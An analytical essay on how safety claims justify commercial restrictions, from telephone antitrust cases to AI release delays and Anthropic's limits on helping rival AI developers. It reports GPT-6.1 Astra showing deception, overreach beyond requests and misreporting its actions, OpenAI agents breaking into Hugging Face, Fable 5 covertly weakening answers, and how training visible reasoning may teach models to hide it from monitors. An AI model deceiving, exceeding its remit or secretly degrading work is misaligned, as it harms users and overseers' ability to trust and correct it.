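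Apple appealed against the fine and maintains that the Act has made its European customers less safe. It is right, at least, that it has less control over the apps they can install. In 2025 one of the new stores began offering a pornography app that Apple would never have accepted. The Act forces Apple to argue over whether such an app is a security problem or simply one it would not have chosen to allow.

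### What counts as a safety justification

In the American cases, the challenger generally begins by showing that a restriction harms competition. The company then offers a legitimate reason for the restriction, and the challenger can answer that the reason is a pretext or that the harm outweighs it. Courts give more weight to the restriction's effects than to intentions. They read internal documents mainly as evidence of those effects, because people who expect a rule to drive out competitors are often right.

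A safety argument can fail in court even if it is sincere. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings and bridges. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that this argument could not justify the ban. The Court reasoned that almost any product can hurt people if it is made badly, and that judges cannot protect the public by "conferring monopoly privileges on the manufacturers". An industry that believes competition is dangerous has to persuade Congress to exempt it from antitrust law.

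This decision concerned only an agreement among competitors, and it did not stop anyone from setting safety standards that all competitors must meet. It distinguishes the claim that a particular product is dangerous from the claim that competition itself is dangerous. Celgene's argument about birth defects was the first kind of claim, while AT&T's argument that no one else could share responsibility for the network came close to the second.

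A safety justification can also stop being valid over time. In the early 1950s, Jerrold Electronics sold equipment for the first cable television systems, but only with a contract for its own engineers to install and service it. The equipment was delicate, few outsiders understood it, and a run of failures could have ruined the new industry's reputation. The government sued, and in 1960 a federal court ruled that the policy had been reasonable at the start, but that Jerrold had not shown it stayed reasonable for as long as it lasted. Because Jerrold had the burden of justifying the policy throughout, the court did not need to identify when it became unlawful. It could not have named a date, since the industry had matured at different speeds in different regions.

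International trade law has to deal with governments that use safety to protect domestic producers. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) allows a country to restrict imports when necessary to protect human life or health, provided the measure is not "a disguised restriction on international trade". Thailand banned foreign cigarettes on health grounds while a state monopoly went on selling Thai ones. In 1990 a GATT panel agreed that smoking was a serious danger but ruled against the ban, because Thailand could have restricted advertising and required warnings for all cigarettes instead.

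Brazil had a stronger case for its ban on imported retreaded tyres, which wear out quickly and pile up in dumps where mosquitoes breed and fires start. In 2007 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted that the ban was necessary to protect health, but they ruled against Brazil because it had exempted its regional trading partners, whose tyres posed the same risks. AT&T's protective device failed in Atlanta for much the same reason.

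### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the FTC, named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists." In parts of the American South, the law banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had a financial reason to keep the ban because it removed their legal competition on Sundays. The two groups never needed to meet. The Baptists supplied a public argument for the ban that politicians could repeat.

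Yandle's theory predicts that rules with both kinds of supporter will pass more easily and last longer than rules with only one. It also predicts that the moralists will tend to care that a rule exists, while the profit-seekers will care how it works. In 1977 Congress in effect required new coal power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air. Mining interests in the eastern states, whose coal was high in sulphur, wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner coal from the west. A simple limit on emissions would have served the environmentalists just as well but the mining interests much worse.

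Finding a bootlegger who profits from a rule does not settle whether the rule is justified. The harm from Sunday drinking did not depend on who profited from the ban. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes. The limits were still a good idea, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. A supporter's profit is a reason to read a rule's details closely, especially any that the stated danger does not require.

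The theory also applies within a single company. An engineer at AT&T could sincerely fear bad equipment on the network while a colleague worked to keep customers from owning telephones. It is probably a mistake to treat either motive as the company's real one.

### Dangers that a court could inspect

In all these disputes, someone outside the company could examine the danger. The FCC could hold hearings on the Carterfone and count the complaints, and the FDA could read Mylan's protocols. A company's lack of data counted against it because the products had been in use for years and real harm would have left evidence. A lack of data means much less when nobody outside the company has used the technology, as with a newly trained AI model.

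Mistakes were also fairly easy to correct. If the Carterfone had damaged the network, AT&T could have disconnected it. Thalidomide comes closest to an exception, since a birth defect is permanent and terrible for the family, but a leak of one laboratory's samples would have harmed a few people, and the FDA could have stopped the tests. None of these companies was guarding something that could do catastrophic damage after a single release and could not be recalled.

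Time also mattered less in the telephone dispute. The Hush-A-Phone's maker waited almost eight years from its complaint to its victory in court, and the last of the certification rules came ten years after the Carterfone decision. These delays cost competitors and customers a great deal of money, but the dispute was still worth settling. An eight-year court case would be too slow to settle a dispute over a restriction that is useful for only a few months.

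## Why have AI companies held models back, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. GPT-2 could extend a sentence or two into several paragraphs of plausible English, and did so better than any earlier model. OpenAI feared that people would use it to fabricate news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. Chatham House, a British policy institute, quotes the company's warning about "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale".

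The refusal broke with custom, because AI researchers normally put their code and models online so that others could check and build on them. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane writes that AI systems therefore left the laboratory with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because people treated them as scientific findings rather than hazardous machines. Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021 to find out how worries about risk had begun to change this.

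### GPT-2's 264 days

OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), when it announced the model. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out 264 days after the announcement, on November 5.

Staged release only works if nobody else publishes an equivalent first, so it depends on coordination among developers, as Shevlane points out. OpenAI had no way to enforce that coordination. That June a student in Munich announced that he had reproduced the model and would publish it, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August two master's students at Brown University published their own full-sized copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

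When OpenAI finally released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but its outside partners had found reasons for concern. Readers in a Cornell study gave the full model's text a credibility score of nearly 7 out of 10, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

The lack of misuse could mean that the fear was exaggerated or that the delay worked. The first looks more likely, because the students' copy had been public for over two months without visible harm. GPT-2's text also often drifted off topic after a few paragraphs, so a propagandist had little reason to prefer it to a cheap human writer. The worry made more sense for later models, and OpenAI presented the delay partly as practice for them.

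Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and it did receive publicity. But it had no product to protect in February 2019. It set up its for-profit arm a month later and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July. Shevlane's thesis examines how such restrictions work and reports slow progress and resistance from the research community. Shevlane does not try to settle whether the danger justified the restriction.

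### OpenAI starts to mention competition

OpenAI never published the weights of its next model, GPT-3, and instead offered hosted access in 2020. It gave three reasons, of which only the last concerned safety: selling access would pay for its research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and hosting made it easier to respond to misuse.

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data, computing power and training method. The company cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", although he expected this to change. A month before the report, OpenAI had written that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness", in a passage quoted by Chatham House.

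Keeping training methods secret can improve safety, because published methods help reckless developers as well as careful ones. But OpenAI also withheld information that would have helped critics evaluate GPT-4 while doing little to help anyone copy it. For example, researchers could not check whether the training data contained the answers to the exam questions used to test the model.

The o1 model, announced in September 2024, wrote out a long chain of reasoning before each answer, but OpenAI showed users only a summary. The company said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation. The monitoring argument is stronger than it first sounds, because a company that shows customers all of a model's reasoning has to train the model to make that reasoning presentable, and this may teach it to hide what its developers most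 need to see. OpenAI therefore left the reasoning without such training and hid it from users. This preserves the company's ability to monitor the model, but outside researchers cannot use the hidden reasoning to do the same.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model that displayed all its reasoning. Altman credited R1 with changing OpenAI's mind and promised users a more detailed view, and OpenAI released fuller summaries in February. Competition had first been a reason to hide the reasoning and was now a reason to show more of it, though the case for monitoring had not changed. OpenAI still withheld the raw text, so the safety reason may have limited how much it would show.

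### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave much more specific reasons for holding the model back than OpenAI had given for GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. It also described a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. On Linux, the model had combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The company said it had found thousands of serious flaws within weeks and that other developers would soon have equally capable models.

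Project Glasswing began with Anthropic and eleven other organisations, which were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits across the participants, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times what Anthropic charged for its best public model, Claude Opus 4.6.

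Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested in Anthropic or agreed to. A trustee would need approval to favour investors with early access, but billions of people use these companies' software, so an impartial chooser would probably have picked them too. The choice of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks is harder to judge, because they protect many other organisations but also got a powerful new tool before their smaller competitors.

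Anthropic gave a clearer criterion when it added about 150 organisations in June. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Around 200 organisations had them at that point.

### Evidence that the danger was real

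In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits. Opus 4.6 turned flaws it found in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times, according to company figures quoted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Willison, an independent software developer, traced the OpenBSD repair through the project's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He thought Anthropic's caution was warranted, though he remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. One of his reasons was that people with nothing to sell were also raising the alarm. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain Linux, said that AI-written security reports had gone from obvious rubbish to real findings in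 about a month.

The best independent evidence comes from AISI. In April it tested Mythos Preview on its 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which no model had finished before. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Nobody was defending the network, so the result shows what the model could do to a weakly protected organisation, not to a well-defended one such as a bank.

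Mozilla reported that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, 180 of which it rated high severity. An earlier effort with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes. The twelvefold increase is large, though this was not a controlled comparison because Mozilla's engineers had also become better at using such models. Mozilla added that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen. This is consistent with a danger that comes from speed and low cost, where the model does in weeks what would take a few rare experts years.

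In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and separately assessed Mythos Preview's abilities to find and exploit flaws, which Anthropic had advertised together. It judged that the model had made a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Attackers have more need of the ability to exploit flaws, so the review supports the restriction better than it supports the publicity about thousands of newly discovered flaws.

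### Marketing, missing evidence and cheaper models

Altman, who ran Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" and compared it to announcing a bomb and then selling people the shelter. Later that spring, OpenAI restricted its own specialised hacking model. In September it launched GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cybersecurity, and limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Altman could still be right about how Anthropic presented its model, but OpenAI's conduct suggests that it took the danger seriously too.

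Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, objected that Anthropic had left out the evidence needed to judge its claims. It had given no false-alarm rate and no comparison with existing security tools. The false-alarm rate matters because a tool that reports 10,000 flaws is of little use if 9,000 of them do not exist.

Anthropic answered that over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched in April, so publishing details would have helped attackers. It instead published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from documents, which let the company prove later that it already had the documents without revealing their contents now. Szilard had wanted journals to record the dates of unpublished papers for a similar reason. Human experts had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89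 per cent of them.

In May Anthropic supplied more of the information Khlaaf had asked for, though still not the comparison with existing tools. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had by then examined 1,752 of the model's reports of serious flaws in open-source software. About 91 per cent of the reports described real flaws, but only 62 per cent described flaws as serious as the model had claimed.

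A security company called AISLE took the code containing several flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models, including one small enough to run on a good home computer, found a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant passage, which removed most of the work of searching millions of lines. Several of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired version of the code. AISLE sells a rival way of finding flaws, so it had a reason to play down Mythos Preview.

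The AISLE and Epoch AI results suggest that cheap models, supported by good software and people, could already do part of the work of finding flaws, while Mythos Preview stood out at exploiting them. Many models could recognise the FreeBSD flaw when shown the code, for example, but Mythos Preview also wrote, without human help, an attack that gave a stranger complete control of the machine. If so, excluded defenders lost less than Anthropic's announcement implied, while excluded attackers lost more.

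A stronger objection is that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying customers on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. AISI found that GPT-5.5 finished the same simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI had added safeguards against misuse, so this was not equivalent to releasing Mythos without restrictions. But OpenAI had decided that it could sell a model of roughly Mythos's ability with filters while Anthropic was still saying that good enough filters did not exist.

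### Was there enough computing power?

Mythos Preview was also expensive to run. In late March, before Anthropic announced the model, Fortune found a draft of the announcement among files the company had left unsecured online. In the draft, Anthropic described the model as very costly to serve and said it wanted to make the model more efficient before any general release. The Financial Times later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic was holding off a wider release until it could serve customers reliably.

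Neither point appears in the April announcement, where Anthropic gives only security reasons for limiting access. The omission matters because a company short of computing power would widen access when it got more machines, while a company worried about misuse would widen it when its safeguards worked.

In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, and before June it also finished the filters for its next model. The timing therefore fits a shortage of capacity, the security reason, or both. Even if capacity was short, the security reason would not be a pretext, since AISI's and Mozilla's results do not depend on how many chips Anthropic had. But caution would have cost the company less revenue than it seemed to, because Anthropic could not have sold the model widely in April anyway.

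The price is similarly ambiguous. Charging five times the price of Opus reflects high running costs and also limits demand when computing capacity is scarce. Because the first $100 million of use was free, Anthropic probably earned little directly from the programme that spring. The larger commercial benefits were a close relationship with some of the world's biggest software buyers and a reputation for having the strongest model.

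### Fable 5 arrives after 63 days

On June 2 Anthropic wrote that general release would require "highly robust safeguards" which, to its knowledge, no AI developer had yet built. On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models.

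Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, considered this proof of a routine, which he sums up in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* as "scare, hype, release". He notes that the signatories of OpenAI's 2019 post on GPT-2 included Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. He also points out that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the Mythos announcement.

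The overlap in people is as consistent with sincerity as with showmanship. People who worried about misuse in 2019 would naturally worry more about a model that wrote 181 working exploits. The valuation is weak evidence too, because Anthropic's revenue was also rising very fast. Marcus is wrong to treat the public release as a reversal, because Anthropic released a related model with filters, not Mythos Preview itself, and kept the less restricted version for approved users.

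His point about the speed is stronger. Companies do not usually finish in a week something they have just described as beyond the whole industry, so Anthropic must have known on June 2 that Fable was nearly ready. The two statements can be reconciled. In the June 2 post, Anthropic wanted safeguards "both strong and precise enough" to let Mythos-level hacking skills into general use, blocking attackers while serving defenders. Fable's filters sent risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 without attempting that precision, even though this diverted some legitimate work. Still, readers of the June 2 post would not have known that a public release was a week away.

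The filters were also imperfect, as the bypass that led to the government's order of June 12 soon showed.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

By June the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. In November the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 per cent of the total had a recorded fix.

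The ledger understates the repairs, since Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws by then and maintainers may patch flaws without telling anyone. Even if the true number of repairs were several times higher, most of the reported flaws would still be open seven months after the project began. By that time, people could download a Chinese model that AISI rated about level with Mythos 5. In the game that produced an ideal window of 168 days, users had finished installing a patch for a single flaw after about 19 weeks, a pace that volunteers with dozens of reports waiting were unlikely to match.

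Anthropic had recognised the problem early. Some partners were using the model to write patches as well as to find flaws, and the company said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. Before Glasswing started, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, said in a comment quoted by Willison that he was spending hours a day on AI-assisted reports, many of them really good. The $4 million in donations looks small beside the $100 million in credits for a model that produces more such reports.

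The low number of fixes is grounds for criticizing how Anthropic used the window, but it does little to support the theory that the danger was invented. If anything, thousands of real, unpatched flaws are a reason to worry about a model that can exploit them. Axios reported that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows.

### Gemini 4 Argon, withheld for 13 days

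Google announced its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30, 2026, and at first gave it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as saying that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google also gave the US government early access and said it would gather feedback from testers. A day earlier, Google's chief executive had joined other technology leaders at the White House to sign a voluntary accord on policing the risks of their own systems.

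Several headlines described the model as too risky for the public, but *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) had said only that it was "rolling out soon". The model reached paying customers on October 13. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that Google was trying to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays and a leadership shake-up at its AI laboratory. The introductory price was $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, due to double after November 30.

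Thirteen days is long enough for testers to report a broken safeguard but far too short for defenders to patch much software, so the delay did very little to give defenders a head start. The restriction Google kept is more meaningful. Members of its Fairwind Program get a version without the cybersecurity safeguards, while everyone else gets a version designed to refuse dangerous requests. Google expanded the program to hundreds more partners on the day of the release.

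Google did publish material for judging that arrangement. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes outside testing of the model's hacking abilities and tests of how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks. But Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders*, cautions that the safety results announced at the launch were Google's own, and that real use might not confirm them.

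### GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI did not release

Two days before Google's announcement, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

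GPT-6.1 Astra posed a different kind of danger from GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI and Anthropic feared what users might do with those two models, so it made sense to choose the users carefully. But a model that misreports its own actions is a hazard to honest customers too, and vetting them doesn't remove that hazard. The fault also lay in the ability OpenAI had meant to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the company had expected a major improvement in handling tasks without human help.

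The commercial evidence is more favourable to OpenAI here than to the company in any of the other cases. OpenAI sold no restricted version, charged nobody for early access, and confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had broken the story. But it had started selling GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it could afford to skip an upgrade. And after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a second incident with a model that ignored limits would have been very expensive.

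The academics quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared it to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone would debate it. He added that OpenAI had released too little information to show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight so that such decisions would not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to pass the tests it had failed might not fix the underlying fault.

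That warning applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor that OpenAI released to paying ChatGPT users and developers on November 17, 50 days after the cancellation. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports OpenAI's claim that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, has a section headed "Blocker Deception", so the company was at least testing for a form of dishonesty. Passing such tests is necessary, but Barez argues that the improvement also has to hold in situations nobody tested.

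| Model | Harm the developer feared | Who had it in the meantime | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Fake and abusive text | Research partners | The full model, after 264 days |
| Mythos Preview | Cyberattacks | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | A related model with filters, after 63 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Cyberattacks | Vetted defenders and the US government | The model with safeguards, after 13 days |
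| GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and overreach by the model itself | No outside customers | A successor, after 50 days |

Developers have delayed releases for much less time since 2019, even though the models have become far more dangerous. Competition is part of the reason, because a leading developer now loses many customers if it delays a release by a few weeks. Developers that host their models can also tighten filters or close accounts after release, so they have less need to be certain beforehand that a model is safe. This makes a short delay easier to defend, provided the filters work on the day the model goes on sale.

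## Are limits on rival AI developers a safety measure?

Fable 5 had filters that withheld help with hacking and biology from people who might attack the public, and another limit that withheld help from people building AI. The limit on AI development is harder to judge because there is no clear line between safety and competition. When AT&T said the Carterfone might damage its network, the FCC could look for a rule that prevented the damage and still let competitors in. If the danger is that AI is advancing too fast, no such rule exists, because a rival adds to the danger just by building a better model, and hindering the rival reduces it.

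AI systems may become more capable faster than anyone learns to control them, and if so, delay is valuable. But any company in the lead could use this argument to justify limits on any competitor, whether or not it believed it.

### Weakened answers without warning

In the system card it published with Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness on "frontier LLM development" (quoted in Willison, 2026), meaning work on building the most advanced language models. Its examples were the systems that prepare training data, the software that spreads training over many chips, and the design of AI chips.

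Fable would still answer such requests, but less well than it could. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by altering the user's request, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, or retraining a small part of the model. Users would get no notice of this, whereas for hacking and biology they saw a notice whenever a filter had passed their request to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Very few organisations build frontier models, so even limits this rare overall could affect most of their relevant work.

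The stated reason came from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). Anthropic worried that it might be "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems" that were as risky as its own but had weaker safeguards. It also admitted that it wasn't obvious whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall. Faster progress leaves less time to study models before they become dangerous and less time for governments to regulate them, but it might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic was therefore unsure of the first premise of its stewardship claim, that helping other developers in this way would cause serious harm.

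### The reversal

Critics objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the limits would hold back AI-dependent research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

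Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, made the most detailed case against the limits on rival developers in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted the visible limits on hacking and biology as consistent, though frustrating. But he could no longer trust Fable in his own field, and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible filter there too. He took the inconsistency as a sign that the measure was mostly meant to protect Anthropic's lead.

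Anthropic walked back the policy the day after the release and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." According to its explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), users can probe a visible filter to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden filter can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly while catching few harmless requests. This explains the inconsistency without any commercial motive, which weakens Lambert's inference.

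The explanation doesn't make the secrecy acceptable. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz believes the explanation was Anthropic's real reason but still condemns the choice. He argues that visibly downgrading ten times as many requests would do less harm than leaving a much larger group of users to wonder whether Fable was sabotaging them, since any odd answer about machine learning could now look deliberate.

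| | At release | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered a flagged request | Fable 5, deliberately weakened | Opus 4.8 in the apps; on the programming interface, a refusal unless the customer had set up a fallback |
| What the user learned | Nothing | That a filter had stopped the request, every time |
| Harmless requests caught | Very few, by Anthropic's estimate | More, at least at first |
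| Full help with building frontier models | Withheld | Withheld |

Anthropic stopped keeping the limit secret but did not remove it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the limit still applies to Fable 5.2 and covers training across many chips, AI chip design, and low-level software for certain non-standard chips. Flagged requests now go to the newer Opus 5. Willison had wanted the company to drop this category of refusals.

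### How well the limit fits the danger

During the reversal, Anthropic gave another reason for the limits. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) that the US and its allies led in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that it did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up (*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The rule on non-standard chips fits this reason well. But protecting a national lead is different from slowing AI down, and it gives no grounds for refusing an American university. Anthropic could answer that it has no reliable way to tell an American university from an adversary, since it could not check users' nationality.

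The original worry was about developers with weaker safeguards, but the filter also applies to developers with good ones. Approved security professionals can get exemptions from some of the limits on hacking, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised that month, announces a similar programme for biology. Anthropic's help page describes no such exemption for AI developers. It would be awkward for Anthropic to vet them itself, since it would have to inspect its competitors' secrets, but an independent evaluator could do it instead.

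Anthropic's wording also suggests a commercial purpose. In the system card, Anthropic calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards". *Refusals and fallback*, its guide for software developers, defines the hacking and biology categories by the harm a request could enable, but defines the AI development category by the company's commercial terms, which restrict help with competing models. This shows that Anthropic was openly using the same filter to enforce a business rule. That does not make the safety reason a pretext, because the company had published its worry about acceleration four months earlier.

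The effect on rivals is probably modest. In June, on a set of very hard programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 29.3 per cent, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 5.7. A developer whom the filter sent to Opus therefore got a much weaker model than Fable, but still a better one on that test than OpenAI was selling. OpenAI and Google can also use their own strong models for research. The limit matters most to developers without a strong model of their own, including the Chinese companies that worry Anthropic and academics like Lambert's colleagues.

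### Should the leader restrain itself?

Jeremy Howard, who had argued in 2023 for open development, proposed the reverse of Anthropic's policy. In a thread that Willison quotes, he wrote that if AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous, the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, and everyone else should have access to it. By definition, he said, the frontier would then stop advancing, and the leader would not pull further ahead. Howard was describing what a company that wants to slow AI down should be willing to accept. He does not want to slow it down himself.

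The proposal would not reliably slow AI. The leader could keep improving its models with human researchers and older AI, and a follower with access to the best model might overtake the leader and advance the frontier. More companies would also reach the frontier, some with poor safeguards, which is what Anthropic fears.

It works much better as a test of sincerity. Anthropic asks others to accept slower progress while it uses the same model in its own research. The system card justified this internal use by concluding that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing senior researchers and had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic apparently considered the model strong enough to keep from rivals, even though it was too weak to meet Anthropic's own threshold for dangerous acceleration. Anthropic could reply that refusing to help a competitor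 does the public little harm and so needs less evidence, but refusing also requires little sacrifice from Anthropic.

In the risk report, Anthropic argues more broadly that staying at the frontier lets it make safety practices cheap enough for others to copy and gives it credibility when it advises governments. It says there are limits to what it would do to keep this position, but doesn't say in the report what would persuade it to give the position up. The argument may be correct, but it makes the company's commercial lead a safety measure, so almost anything that helps the business counts as helping the public. A rival equally confident in its own caution could use the same argument to justify hindering Anthropic.

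### Contracts, copying and redactions

Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. The company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such terms are standard in the industry, and Meta's licence for Llama 2 contained a related one. The commercial gain is plain, since no company wants its product to help a customer replace it. The safety case is that the terms deny help to careless developers. The system card adds that a model with hidden goals could do the most damage while working inside another frontier developer, so keeping Claude out of that work reduces the risk. (The first version of Fable's limits sat oddly with this, because it had the model secretly give other developers worse help on purpose.)

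The contract is a poor safety tool because it bans careful and careless rivals alike, and the careful ones are more likely to obey. Anthropic acknowledged this when it justified the filters as a way to stop "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

Measures against distillation have a better safety case. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, which passes on much of the other model's ability but not necessarily its safeguards. It also saves the copier much of the cost of developing a model, so preventing it protects Anthropic's investment. Unlike the contract, these measures leave a rival free to build a competing model by its own methods.

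Anthropic is especially strict about a model's reasoning, which Lambert thinks is unusually good training material. Fable refuses attempts to extract its reasoning and doesn't pass them to a weaker model. This also affects ordinary customers, because asking the model to write out its reasoning in a fixed format can trigger a refusal, according to the developer guide. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for these refusals even when the model produced nothing, to deter people from probing the filter. Lambert also finds Anthropic's claims about copying by Chinese companies too vague to believe fully. He suspects that the companies being copied could stop it only by making their models much less intelligent, and that they avoid saying so. If this guess is right, they tolerate some of the danger to keep their products attractive.

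Anthropic has also withheld evidence about itself. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers.

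This is plausible, because a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would help anyone trying to do the same. But it would help a commercial rival just as much. Anthropic's February report had marked one redaction as "intellectual property protection", and research methods could easily be withheld for either reason. Withholding this evidence harms the public more than the filters do, because the evidence concerns how fast Anthropic itself is adding to the danger it cites. Showing it to METR was much better than showing it to nobody, but readers have to take METR's conclusion largely on trust. That conclusion also strengthens Howard's complaint, because Anthropic's own research was speeding up while it used filters to withhold the same help from others.

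### Refusing alone and slowing down together

American antitrust law usually lets a company acting alone choose whom to help. The main exception is for companies with monopoly power, and courts apply it narrowly. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a ski company in Aspen that had stopped selling a joint ticket with its smaller rival, even though the ticket was profitable. Anthropic had strong competitors in June 2026, so its limits on Fable were probably lawful, whatever its motive.

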